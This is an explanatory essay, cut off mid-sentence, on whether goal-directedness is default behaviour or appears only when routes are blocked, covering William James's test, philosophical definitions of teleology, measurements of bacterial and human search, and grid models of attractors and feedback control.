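# Is goal-directedness a system's default behaviour, or does it show only when its routes are blocked?

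## William James's test and the question it raises

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to reach or keep a particular state, called its goal, across a range of circumstances. The word "goal" implies no conscious purpose unless a writer says so. A thirsty person looking for water is goal-directed, and so, in a modest way, is a thermostat. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether embryos, single cells and computer programs are. One old test is to obstruct the system and watch whether it reaches the same state by another route. The American psychologist William James gave this blocked-route test its best-known form in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has since built on it to argue that cells, tissues and machines have degrees of intelligence. It is less clear what passing the test shows, or whether an unobstructed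 system has a goal at all.

### Filings, bubbles, Romeo and the frog

In the opening chapter of the *Principles*, James asks which habits and reflexes belong in psychology, since they look mechanical but often produce the same useful results as deliberate acts. He approaches the question through a few everyday comparisons.

William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never pass round its edge. Romeo heads for Juliet in as straight a line as the filings when nothing is in his way, but if a wall is built between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James also compared air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles blown into the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface, but an inverted jar full of water traps them against its upturned bottom, although a short descent to the rim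 would free them. A frog that needs air also swims straight up, but under the same jar it explores until it has gone down, round the rim and up to the air.

With no obstacle present, Romeo and the filings both move in a straight line, and so do the frog and the bubbles. A system's default path is what it does when nothing interferes with it. In these examples, nobody could tell from the default path which movers have a goal. The difference appears only under perturbation, meaning any outside change that pushes a system off its default path or stops that path from working.

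Under conditions *c*, a system takes a path *p*(*c*) and finishes in a state *e*(*c*). Changing *c* changes *e*(*c*) for the filings, which finish on the card instead of the magnet. For Romeo, it changes *p*(*c*) but not *e*(*c*). An observer who has seen only one set of conditions can't tell which pattern a system follows, because a single path and end fit both patterns, and watching the same unobstructed run again would not help. James similarly wrote that with inorganic materials, new conditions produce "each time a different apparent end", whereas an intelligent agent alters its activity and keeps its end.

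James also concluded that "the idea of the yet unrealized end" helps to determine what an intelligent agent does, whereas the end that the filings reach is a passive result of what pushed them. A teleological explanation, from the Greek *telos* (an end), explains what a system does by the end it serves or pursues.

An experimenter can also obstruct a system by altering its body. James took his example from the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger, whose experiments of 1853 started a long dispute over headless frogs. In *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, Klein (2016) describes the procedure as later physiologists taught it. The experimenter destroys the frog's brain but spares the spinal cord, hangs the animal from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter washes the frog, waits five minutes, amputates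 that foot and applies the acid again. The frog then typically tries the other foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

Pflüger and the English writer George Henry Lewes thought no mere mechanism could do this. They argued that if acid on the right side fired the right leg as a trigger fires its own barrel of a shotgun, amputation would prevent the wiping and the left leg would stay still. James reported their argument without endorsing it. He noted that the stump does sometimes just wave through the air, and that many frogs first move the stump uselessly, then pause, then make a quick pass with the other foot.

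### From a mark of mind to a definition of intelligence

James described the pattern as "the fixed end, the varying means". Modern writers usually give a tidier sentence, "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, print it as a quotation from the *Principles*. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, more carefully call it a definition "attributed to" James. The sentence does not appear in his passage on Romeo and the frog. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, loosen it to a degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means.

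James offered a "mark and criterion" for recognising mentality, and used it to decide which actions his book should cover. The newer wording is instead a definition of something that comes in degrees, and it omits the idea of the end. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) invoke James's sense of intelligence, but by a goal they mean only a state that the system has some ability to reach despite obstacles.

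James denied that the filings have an end of their own. McMillen and Levin, however, describe a bar magnet moving towards its counterpart as "simple goal directed behavior", which an impediment can stop, and they reserve intelligence for systems that survey their surroundings for another path. James therefore treats a detour as evidence that a thing has an end, whereas McMillen and Levin treat it as evidence that a system pursues its goal intelligently. On their usage, the magnet is goal-directed by default, and being stopped by an obstacle such as James's card shows only that it lacks intelligence.

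James's test fell out of favour for much of the century that followed. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, traces how behaviourists such as John B. Watson and B. F. Skinner tried to explain animal behaviour without appealing to purpose. They never fully explained how animals reach the same end by different means. Skinner grouped together all movements with the same effect, such as a rat's various ways of pressing a lever, but he did not explain how rewarding a press with the right paw could strengthen a press with the left paw or the nose.

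Engineers had less trouble with the idea, because they built machines that correct themselves. An open-loop process runs without checking its result. A toaster on a timer, for example, heats for two minutes whatever the state of the bread. A closed-loop process measures the gap between the present state and a stored target, called the set point, and acts to reduce it. A thermostat with a set point of 20 degrees and a reading of 17 keeps the heater on until the 3-degree gap closes. James got a similar contrast from the philosopher Otto Liebmann, who remarked that a clock running slow cannot notice its error and try to correct it.

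A closed loop is not enough to pass James's test, though. The thermostat corrects for an open window or a cold night, but only by running the heater. If the heater runs out of fuel, the thermostat just keeps the switch closed, much as the filings keep pressing against the card.

### Three answers

If a system does get round the obstacle, one answer is that the goal was there all along and the obstacle only gave an observer evidence of it. On this view, Romeo wanted Juliet before there was a wall between them. This is the natural reading of James, for whom the idea of the end is already at work in the agent. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) similarly holds that observers detect agency best by perturbing a system, and that such detection is fallible. Levin takes a similar position when he claims that normal development hides the competence of cells. Anyone who takes this position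 has to say what the goal is, apart from the behaviour that reveals it. Romeo's goal can be described as a desire, but for a spinal cord or a clump of cells it would have to be something else, perhaps a stored set point that an experimenter could find and rewrite.

Another view is that having a goal just is the ability to get round obstacles, with no further fact behind that ability. Levin and Resnik also lean towards this view when they set a minimum standard for intelligence. A system must keep working towards its goal despite difficulties and be able to reach it from different starting points. A thermostat meets this standard, but a chunk of granite does not. An ability can exist without being used, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Romeo can therefore still have a goal when his path is clear, because having one consists in what he would do if there were a wall. The stronger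 claim, that the obstacle creates the goal, seems hard to defend, since it implies that Romeo has no interest in Juliet until he meets a wall.

These two positions agree about most ordinary cases but disagree about unusual ones. Suppose Romeo has broken both legs and has nobody to carry a message. If his goal is an inner state, he still has it, but if it is the ability to reach Juliet by one route or another, he has lost it. Levin and Resnik hold that a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it spontaneously aborts, and that an agent can pursue a goal it cannot attain. This fits the inner-state view better than the ability view, unless the ability belongs to embryos in general, even when a particular embryo fails.

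The deflationary answer is that the rerouting is a by-product of rules that don't refer to where the system ends up. Emergence is the usual name for order that arises when parts follow local rules that don't specify it. A stream that meets a boulder flows round it and still reaches the valley, though each parcel of water moves only as gravity and the surrounding water push it. The stream appears to reach a fixed end by varying means, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

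The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley reached this kind of verdict about the frog itself in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). He described a frog with its spinal cord cut across and acid on its side, below the cut. The frog wipes with the foot on that side, and if someone holds that limb still, it eventually uses the other foot. Huxley allowed that a whole, reasoning frog could do nothing more purposive, but he concluded that this one "is not acting from purpose" and is a "mere insensible machine". He argued by analogy with people, since a man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing in his feet, but his legs draw up when someone tickles the soles.

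Pflüger and Huxley considered much the same behaviour and reached opposite conclusions. Part of their disagreement disappears once the word "goal" no longer implies consciousness, because a spinal cord that feels nothing might still tend, across a range of circumstances, towards a state in which the skin is free of acid. Part of it remains, because two reflexes could in principle produce the detour, one that moves the near leg when acid touches the skin and another that moves the far leg if the irritation lasts. Someone who identifies goals with abilities may count that pair of reflexes as a small goal, while someone who holds the by-product view will count it as two reflexes.

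Finding the rules does not settle the matter. Brains also run on chemistry, as McMillen and Levin point out, and few people conclude from this that Romeo wants nothing. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) distinguish weak emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole is reducible in principle to that of the parts, from strong emergence, in which it is not. They reject strong emergence and hold that weakly emergent goals have a place in biology. They also separate whether a system has a goal from whether it is useful to explain the system by one. "The heart is for pumping blood" is a good short explanation where the full mechanical account would fill a book, but the heart is a poor candidate for having a goal of its own, since it cannot maintain itself outside the body. A defender of the by-product view therefore has to show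 that the local rules account for the rerouting and that adding a goal would not improve explanation or prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that this kind of improvement is what justifies talk of goals.

### Evidence for a goal and what a goal consists in

The word "criterion" can mean either a sign that something is present or what its presence consists in. Klein illustrates the difference with an old-fashioned library. A card in the catalogue is a good sign that the book is on the shelf, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the book's being there, and nobody thinks that the book's presence consists in the card. On Klein's account, the parties to the frog dispute argued over whether the choice of means was a reliable sign of consciousness, and none of them took it to be necessary or sufficient for consciousness.

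If rerouting is a sign of a goal in this sense, it can mislead in both directions. The stream passes the test without having a goal, and a system that has one may fail because the obstacle is too high, because it cannot sense the way round, or because the way round is awkwardly shaped. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) describes a dog that must first move away from its goal to get round a fence, and treats success as a measure of patience or foresight. A dog that stays at the fence may lack foresight, but no one would infer that it has lost interest in what is on the other side. Likewise, the filings' failure at the card cannot alone prove that they have no goal. The main reason to think they have none is that magnetism explains everything they do.

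If instead having a goal consists in rerouting around obstacles, a detour is itself goal-directedness and cannot be a false sign of it. It is then uncertain how many obstacles, and of what kinds, a system must get around to count as having a goal.

On either view, a single detour is weak evidence of a goal, since a designer or natural selection could have supplied a second reflex for that obstacle. Varied obstacles make a better test. James cited the physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who removed the cerebral hemispheres from frogs and found that they would often still swim down and out from under a glass bell. A brainless frog also turned over from its back with one leg sewn up, which takes quite different movements from usual. With each new kind of obstacle, a sceptic must suppose another special-purpose reflex, and after enough of them a goal begins to look like the simpler explanation.

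## Defining goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity

If systems with goals are distinguished by their ability to get round many kinds of obstacle, we should be able to define goal-directedness without mentioning minds or purposes. From the 1940s onwards, several biologists, engineers and philosophers tried to do this, and most relied on two properties. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path toward the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to find a path to the same goal from many different starting points. An observer can check for both from outside the system, so a definition based on them could apply in the same sense to Romeo, a headless frog and a missile.

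### Russell's list and the feedback definition

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell listed five marks of goal-directed activity in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), an abridged chapter of his 1945 book. He thought these marks were normal but not invariable. Action stops when it reaches the goal, and usually continues if it does not. It may switch to another method, or rely more on one method when another falls short. It can reach the same end in different ways and from different beginnings, so the end is more constant than the method. Finally, conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

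Russell applied the list to tissues and single cells as well as whole animals, and he did not think it implied conscious purpose. One of his examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached inside a tube. When an experimenter directs irritating particles at it, it first bends away. If the particles keep coming, it reverses the current that its hairs produce, then contracts into the tube, and finally breaks its attachment and swims off. A dung beetle that has lost its hind legs rolls its ball with its middle legs and the stumps, but one that has lost only its fore legs is helpless.

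In another of Russell's cases, an experimenter supplies the end instead of blocking the route to it. After a mammal loses a lot of blood, its bone marrow makes red cells until their number is back to normal, and after a transfusion of extra blood, its body destroys the surplus. If the experimenter bleeds a rabbit and then quickly replaces the blood, neither process occurs. A fixed response to bleeding would have occurred anyway, so the lack of a response suggests that the process depends on the number of red cells.

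Russell believed that no inorganic system behaved in this way. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had already argued otherwise in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They identified teleological behaviour with negative feedback, the closed-loop correction found in a thermostat, so a homing torpedo counted as teleological. The philosopher Matthew Tugby notes in *Teleology* that they took the purpose to belong to the machine itself. Rosenblueth and Wiener later pointed out that a weapon could pursue victims its designer never meant to harm. But a machine with badly adjusted feedback may overshoot its target every time and never settle, so it is awkward to define its goal as the state it reaches.

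### Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite defined goal-directed behaviour without specifying its mechanism. He used the term "variancy" for the range of surrounding conditions under which a system's behaviour would reach a given goal. Behaviour is plastic if its variancy includes more than one set of conditions. This requirement is easy to meet, but plasticity comes in degrees, because one system's variancy can be much wider than another's.

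Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), tried to define what makes a response fit its circumstances. He called the relation directive correlation. Suppose a hen pecks at a grain. Let *c* be the position of the grain at time *t*₀, when the hen sees it. At a slightly later time *t*₁, the grain lies at *e*(*c*) and the hen aims its beak at *r*(*c*). The goal *G* is to have the grain in its beak at time *t*₂. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to *G*, if there is a set *C* of at least two possible values of *c* such that:

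- any change of *c* within *C* changes both *e*(*c*) and *r*(*c*), and
- for any *c* and *c*′ in *C*, the response *r*(*c*) together with the circumstances *e*(*c*′) leads to *G* if *c* = *c*′, and otherwise does not.

Each response therefore suits its own circumstances and no others in the set. A mechanical hen that always pecks at the same spot sometimes hits a grain but fails the first condition. Most of the values in *C* do not occur on a given occasion, so a hen with a grain in front of it satisfies the definition because of where it would have pecked if the grain had been elsewhere. On this definition, the hen's peck can have a goal even if nobody disturbs the hen.

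The American philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the idea in *The Structure of Science* (1961) in terms of a system's parts. Suppose the states of parts *A*, *B* and *C* together put a system *S* in a goal state *G*. Some changes in *A* would take *S* out of *G* if *B* and *C* stayed the same. Nagel called these primary variations. *S* is "directively organized" with respect to *G* if, for some range of primary variations, the other parts change in a way that keeps *S* in *G* or brings it back. Human blood, for example, is about 90 per cent water. If extra water enters it, the kidneys, muscles and skin alter their activity and the proportion stays roughly constant. The wider the range of changes the parts can compensate for, the more directively organised the system is. Nagel thought that calling this proportion a goal only emphasised the end of the process, and that a description of the mechanism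 could in principle replace talk of a goal.

### The marble and the pendulum

A marble pushed away from the bottom of a bowl rolls back, and a pendulum disturbed by wind eventually comes to rest at its lowest point. Both return after disturbances and reach the same end from many starting points, but few people would say that either has a goal. James's test would exclude the marble, because a ridge inside the bowl would stop it as the card stops the filings. A definition based only on recovery from disturbances and variety of starting points leaves out whether a system can get around an obstacle.

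Sommerhoff and Nagel excluded such cases by requiring a kind of independence, which Nagel called orthogonality. For Sommerhoff, physical law must not fix how the system responds to its circumstances. A different hen could always peck slightly to the left of the grain without violating any law, but a pendulum cannot respond to a push by swinging ever further out. Nagel required that the states of a system's parts at a single moment be compatible in any combination. His example was James Watt's governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. A pendulum has no connection of this kind that could be removed, because gravity gives the bob an acceleration of −*g* sin *θ* along its arc, where *θ* is the pendulum's angle from the vertical and *g* is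 the acceleration of free fall.

The requirement gives the expected answer for these examples, but it depends on what an observer treats as removable. Once the governor is attached, mechanical laws link the spread of its arms to the engine's speed. Nagel treats the two as independent by imagining the governor disconnected. Somebody could similarly reshape the bowl so that the same displacement of the marble produced a different force. A defender of Nagel can reply that the governor is a separate part that would still exist if disconnected, whereas the force on the marble is not a part. The distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how a system is built, and the original hope was to define goals by behaviour.

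Another option is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree. Tugby is sympathetic to this, and Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to include a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. The marble rolls back after a push inside the bowl but doesn't return if someone takes it out, while a homing missile can correct for much more. The drawback is that almost anything that settles into a stable state then has a goal by default, and the interesting question becomes how wide a range of disturbances it can handle.

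### A cat at an empty mousehole

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole still seems to be trying to catch a mouse. There is no mouse to send the cat a feedback signal, and no route leads to one, so it is hard to see how the cat's behaviour can be plastic with respect to catching a mouse. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, mention Scheffler's similar point about people who look for the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone.

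The cat's crouching also fits several goals equally well. The cat might be waiting for a mouse or for other prey, and if nothing comes out of the hole, watching it longer will not show which. Scheffler added that the cat would go to a bowl of cream if one appeared. If having a goal means being in a condition that would lead to it under suitable circumstances, the cat seems to be crouching for cream as much as for mice.

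Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, argues that explaining the cat's goal by what it would do if a mouse appeared runs into problems familiar from the study of dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that an object can have without ever showing it. Philosophers once hoped to define each disposition by a conditional, for example that a wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts off the supply at the moment of contact. The wire is live until then, but the conditional is false because no current would flow. In Tugby's version, the cat's owner would offer it salmon just as the mouse came out. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, although it had been waiting for one.

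David Lewis tried to repair the definition of dispositions by adding that the object must keep the relevant internal properties long enough to respond. This deals with the salmon, which changes the cat's state of mind, but not with interference that leaves the animal unchanged, such as strange shadows that always make a hawk miss its prey. The definition can also fail in the opposite way, when something behaves as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Tugby treats the bowl of cream as such a case, since the cat would pursue cream although cream was not the goal of its crouching.

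The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered another repair, which is to say that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles. But nobody can list every obstacle in advance. If an obstacle is anything that would prevent success, the proposal means only that the cat would succeed unless something stopped it, which is true of any goal.

These examples also complicate the blocked-route test, because the obstacle may change the goal it is supposed to reveal. Tugby cites a case from the philosopher Lowell Nissen in which someone wants to unlock a door but would give up if they saw an intimidating lock. An experimenter who fitted such a lock and saw the person walk away would be wrong to conclude that the person had never wanted to open the door.

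### Goal-directedness as a power

If goal-directedness is a disposition, like the fragility of an unbroken glass, a system can have it even when nothing blocks its route, though its default behaviour may not show it. This is a version of the view that having a goal is an ability to get round obstacles. However, the difficulties with conditionals show that this ability cannot simply be a list of what the system would do.

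Tugby therefore reverses the order of explanation. He holds that dispositions, or powers, are real properties and that they make the conditionals true. A power is directed at a type of outcome whether or not that outcome occurs. A system is goal-directed if it is complex enough to have a power that can work from different starting points and despite various disturbances. A thermostat that nobody ever switches on can still have this power. Tugby calls such goal-directedness latent and contrasts it with the active goal-directedness of a missile in flight.

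A disposition is masked when something stops it from showing without removing it. A glass packed in thick foam is still fragile, even though it survives a fall. If goals are powers, a system can fail the blocked-route test because something masks its power. This gives the ability view a better answer to the case of Romeo with two broken legs. Tugby allows that the interfering factor may be inside the system, so Romeo may still have the power to seek out Juliet even though his injuries mask it. However, there is no general rule for telling whether an injury masks a power or destroys it.

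Critics complain that this directedness is no clearer than the goals it is meant to explain. The philosopher David Armstrong objected that an unused power would have to point to something that does not exist. Tugby replies that it points to a type of event, such as breaking, and that types exist even if they never have an instance. His reply requires believing in abstract entities, which many philosophers reject. Impossible goals are harder for him to explain, because someone may try to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, but it is odd to say that anyone has the power to do so. Tugby concedes that deliberate human action may need a separate account.

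The power account implies there is a fact about whether the cat's active power is for catching mice or for finding cream, but the cat crouches the same way in either case. To find out which it is, a researcher would have to vary the situation or look inside the cat. The account therefore gives a reason to think that an unobstructed system can have a goal, but no new way to detect one.

### McShea's directing fields

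Tugby places goal-directedness inside the system, while the biologist Daniel McShea, in the online essay *Teleology*, looks at what surrounds it. He proposes that every goal-directed system consists of an entity moving within a larger field that directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the target ship. For a migrating cell in an embryo, it may be a chemical gradient. Because the field is much larger than the entity, it can direct the entity from many starting points (plasticity) and after many wrong turns (persistence). This explanation requires no influence from the future.

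McShea divides the entity's movement into "upper direction", which comes from the field, and freedom, which comes from local causes. If someone moves a helium balloon three centimetres to the left, for example, the atoms inside keep zigzagging, but their average position shifts by the same distance. He uses the balloon only to show how a larger thing can direct smaller things that keep some freedom of their own, and does not think the atoms have goals. A goal-directed entity needs both upper direction and freedom, since without freedom it would never wander and would have no errors to correct.

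On this theory, a system's surroundings help determine whether it is goal-directed. A torpedo in storage has no sound field to direct it, but Tugby would say its goal-directedness is latent. Lee and McShea accept that the same entity can be more goal-directed in some circumstances than in others.

The theory does little to exclude the difficult cases. James's filings lie in a magnetic field and the marble in a gravitational one, and McShea's collaborator Gunnar Babcock argues that goal-directedness occurs in non-living nature. The field also explains only part of the behaviour, since a bacterium with no working receptors would drift through the same gradient without following it. The philosopher's stone does not exist, so no field spreads from it to guide the people who seek it. McShea speculates that human wants are themselves large-scale fields in the brain, within which thoughts and actions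 move.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, propose a rival account in which goal-directed activity can be correct or mistaken. Blood should clot at a wound, but it sometimes clots inside an artery and blocks it. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect an injury indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that the injury exposes to the blood. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, and they argue that organisms can make mistakes because different events can present similar markers. Their account explains why a clot can be a failure even when the process runs smoothly, which persistence and plasticity alone cannot explain. It also gives a reason to exclude the marble, which cannot roll to the bottom by mistake. But the account requires a standard of correctness, which they base on needs such as survival,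 and a torpedo has no such needs.

### Measuring bacteria and a human finger

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and tried to measure persistence and plasticity in systems that most people already accept as goal-directed. For persistence, they compare movement toward the goal with chance. If *f* is the fraction of moves that bring the entity closer to the goal, and *f*₀ is the fraction expected from random movement in the same space, then persistence is

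*P* = (*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀).

An entity that moves at random scores 0 for persistence on average, and one that always moves closer to the goal scores 1. Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*s*, where *s* is the slope of the line relating path length to starting distance from the goal. If every path is as short as possible, the slope is 1 and so is *Q*. This is narrower than the usual idea of plasticity, because it measures only how directly the entity reaches the goal from different distances.

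Lee and McShea's first data came from *Escherichia coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, with the concentration of an attractive chemical rising steadily along the channel. These bacteria swim in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn them in random directions, and the runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea divided the channel into bands and recorded every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) went up the gradient. Chance would give 50 per cent, so persistence was about 0.045. It stayed between roughly 0.03 and 0.05 along most of the channel. At the two ends it was about −0.01 and 0.16, which Lee and McShea attribute to how they sampled the paths.

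Measuring plasticity required an end point, so the researchers used an arbitrary line across the channel as the goal. Plasticity was 0.71 for one line and 0.50 for another at a higher concentration. They counted only the bacteria that reached the line during the recording, which favoured short paths.

In the human experiment, one person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving a finger along a grid. In 40 searches from the centre of the plate, the person first felt the heat at an average of about four grid units (roughly 10 centimetres) from the source. Within that distance, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. From four to twelve units away, it was between 0.09 and 0.26, probably because the person avoided the edges and covered new ground systematically. Plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of starting distance added between five and six units to the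 typical path.

| Measure | Bacteria | Human finger |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | About 0.03 to 0.05 in most of the channel | 0.39 to 0.48 near the source, 0.09 to 0.26 at moderate distances |
| Plasticity | 0.71 and 0.50, for two goal lines | 0.18 |

The tasks were too different for these figures to show that bacteria are more plastic than people, and Lee and McShea warn against the comparison. They nevertheless cite the contrast as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. Their thought experiment supports this better. One person zigzags toward a goal, getting slightly closer with almost every step but covering a great distance. Another makes many tiny, aimless movements and then takes a few long strides straight to the goal. The zigzagging person is more persistent, and the other is more plastic.

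The measures cannot identify a goal, because the experimenter must choose one before counting moves. They also cannot show that a system has a goal. A marble sinking slowly through treacle to the bottom of a bowl would get closer at every step by the most direct path and score close to 1 on both measures. Lee and McShea treat persistence as a bias toward the goal from wherever the entity is, whatever disturbance put it there. Their results show that goal-directed movement can vary by degrees, but neither experiment blocked a route or tested whether the bacteria or the person could find another way when the usual one failed.

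### Okasha's verdict

The philosopher Samir Okasha doubts that any definition based on behaviour will work in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). He argues that no such definition can exclude the marble, pick out a single goal and allow for failure all at once. Persistence does not even fit human action very well, since people often change their minds or give up. He thinks we call human actions goal-directed because they come from a mental representation of a goal. He asks separately whether goal attributions are literally true in three areas of biology.

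Okasha thinks that inner representations probably cause some animal behaviour, because if they cause much of what humans do, evolution and the similarity of nervous systems make it likely that they do the same in other animals. But a detour around an obstacle is not enough to show this. *Portia* spiders take such detours when hunting, even when they lose sight of the prey, and they seem to study the terrain before setting off. According to Okasha, experiments show that the spider follows a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its field of view. The spider would pass James's test, but Okasha thinks it would be a mistake to explain its route by beliefs and desires.

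Evolutionary biologists often say that an organism is trying to maximise its reproductive success. Okasha regards this as a useful metaphor, because an organism's traits usually evolved to serve the same overall end. The metaphor fails when those traits conflict. The liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and cling to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The ant's foraging helps it survive, but its climbing endangers it, so a biologist who treated the ant as a single agent with one goal would misunderstand it.

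Okasha is most sceptical about development and physiology, the processes that Russell and Nagel were especially keen to include. He accepts that tadpoles reliably become frogs and that bodies keep a steady temperature, but he questions whether such processes have anything important in common, or whether people group them together because each looks like the work of someone with a purpose. The biologist Ernst Mayr had proposed that a genetic program guides them all, but Okasha objects that genes respond too much to their surroundings to be a fixed set of instructions. He thinks the best remaining candidate for what they share is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. If development turns out to have no such state, Okasha would conclude that people project goals onto it.

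## Mechanisms that reach the same end by different routes

Okasha's best candidate for what goal-directed processes share is an inner state that represents the endpoint, but not every mechanism that reaches the same end by different routes needs one. Four mechanisms, from least to most powerful, are rolling downhill, correcting a measured error, changing settings at random, and planning with a map. Rolling downhill requires no such state, whereas planning uses a map that shows the target.

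A small grid is enough to compare the mechanisms. Squares are labelled (column, row). A mover starts at S (1,3) and can step one square at a time up, down, left or right. The target is T (5,3), and a wall three squares long stands between S and T.

```
row 5    .   .   .   .   .
row 4    .   .   #   .   .
row 3    S   .   #   .   T
row 2    .   .   #   .   .
row 1    .   .   .   .   .
```

Without the wall, all four movers described below take the same four steps along row 3, so their default path doesn't show which mechanism each one uses. With the wall, the shortest route takes eight steps.

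### Descent into a basin of attraction

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system tends to move. Its basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the system tends to move towards it. Complexity Explorer's *basin of attraction*, a glossary entry from the Santa Fe Institute, compares the basin to a drainage basin, where all surface water flows towards the lowest point.

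We can put a slope on the grid by giving each square a height equal to its distance in steps from T, ignoring the wall. The mover steps to a lower neighbouring square, goes sideways if it has a choice, and stops when no open neighbour is lower. Its only input is the height of the squares around it, and it does not store T's position. From S, at height 4, it steps to (2,3), at height 3. The next square along is wall and the other three neighbours are at height 4, so the mover stays there. It cannot get past any obstacle that requires a climb before the descent, just as James's bubbles cannot get past the jar.

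With the same wall, the mover still reaches T from any square in rows 1 and 5 or columns 4 and 5, which is 16 of the 22 open squares. From the other six, it ends up at (2,3). If someone pushes the mover from (2,4) up to (2,5), it will then reach T.

Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. A system is far from equilibrium when a continuous flow of energy or matter sustains it, as in a living cell. Heylighen argues that such attractors explain persistence, plasticity and negative feedback without any influence from the future. The system automatically compensates for a perturbation as long as it stays in the same basin of attraction. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) looks for the origin of such systems in networks of chemical reactions that maintain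 themselves.

The energy requirement excludes a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which is at equilibrium, but not a candle flame, which recovers its shape after a light puff of air and goes out after a strong one. The grid is also a problem for treating attractors as goals. The wall has turned (2,3) into an attractor with its own small basin, which would mean that blocking the route has given the mover a second goal. James took this kind of change as a sign that the filings had no end of their own.

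Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar definition in 2020. He defined an optimizing system as one that reaches one of a few target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, called its basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both what does the work and what is worked on, such as builders and the house they are building. On the grid, the mover and its surroundings form an optimizing system with one target square and a basin of 16 squares.

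Critics have raised several objections to this definition:

- The clause about perturbations adds little, because a system that is still in the basin will head for the target anyway.
- The definition may include too much. Living things tend towards death from almost any starting point. A defender can reply that there are too many ways of being dead for death to count as a small target.
- An observer can call whatever state a system ends in its target. *Defining optimization* lists this among its difficult cases, along with simple attractors that fit most definitions but are too dull to interest anyone.
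- A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in a single step seems to optimize, but it never moves gradually towards its answer.
- An agent can learn. It can steer many different environments towards a goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, and a basin of attraction does not capture this.

Flint's definition also does not specify which part of the system does the optimizing, and this may be an advantage. A person's liver helps them earn money, since they would die without it, but it would be odd to say that the liver optimizes for money.

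### Negative feedback and Powers's test

A feedback controller has two inputs, a measurement and a set point. Unlike the downhill mover, it supplies its own push, so an engineer can change its goal by changing the set point, without altering the surroundings.

Suppose a steady disturbance would shift some variable by *d* from its set point if the controller were off. Let *x* be the error that remains when the controller is on. The controller pushes back by *G* units for each unit of error, where *G* is the loop gain. The remaining error is therefore the disturbance minus the correction:

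*x* = *d* − *Gx*, so *x* = *d* / (1 + *G*).

If a cold night would leave a room 10 degrees below the set point without heating, and the gain is 9, the heater makes up 9 degrees and the room settles 1 degree below the set point. A gain of 99 would cut the error to 0.1 degrees. This kind of controller cannot remove the error completely, because with no error it would supply no heat.

High gain can make errors grow if corrections arrive late. Suppose each correction depends on the error one step earlier. With *d* = 10 and *G* = 9, an error of 10 becomes 10 − 90 = −80, then 10 + 720 = 730, and the swings keep growing.

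A controller that responds only to errors cannot act until one occurs. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a 1956 textbook by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, gives the example of a heated water bath that cannot respond to an approaching cold flask until the water begins to cool. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, contrast such error-driven control with the response of a cow in a stream of icy air. Nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold early enough for its body to produce more heat before its blood cools. In their example, the blood temperature rises.

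On the grid, the feedback mover measures how many columns and rows separate it from T and drives its motors to reduce both numbers. At (2,3), the gap is three columns, so with a gain of 9 it pushes against the wall with a force of 27 units. Raising the gain only makes it push harder. Feedback works well against disturbances that more or less of the same action can correct. It fails at an obstacle if the way round requires the error to grow for a while.

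The error formula also gives an experimenter a way to find out what a system is controlling. The American control theorist William Powers described the procedure in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973):

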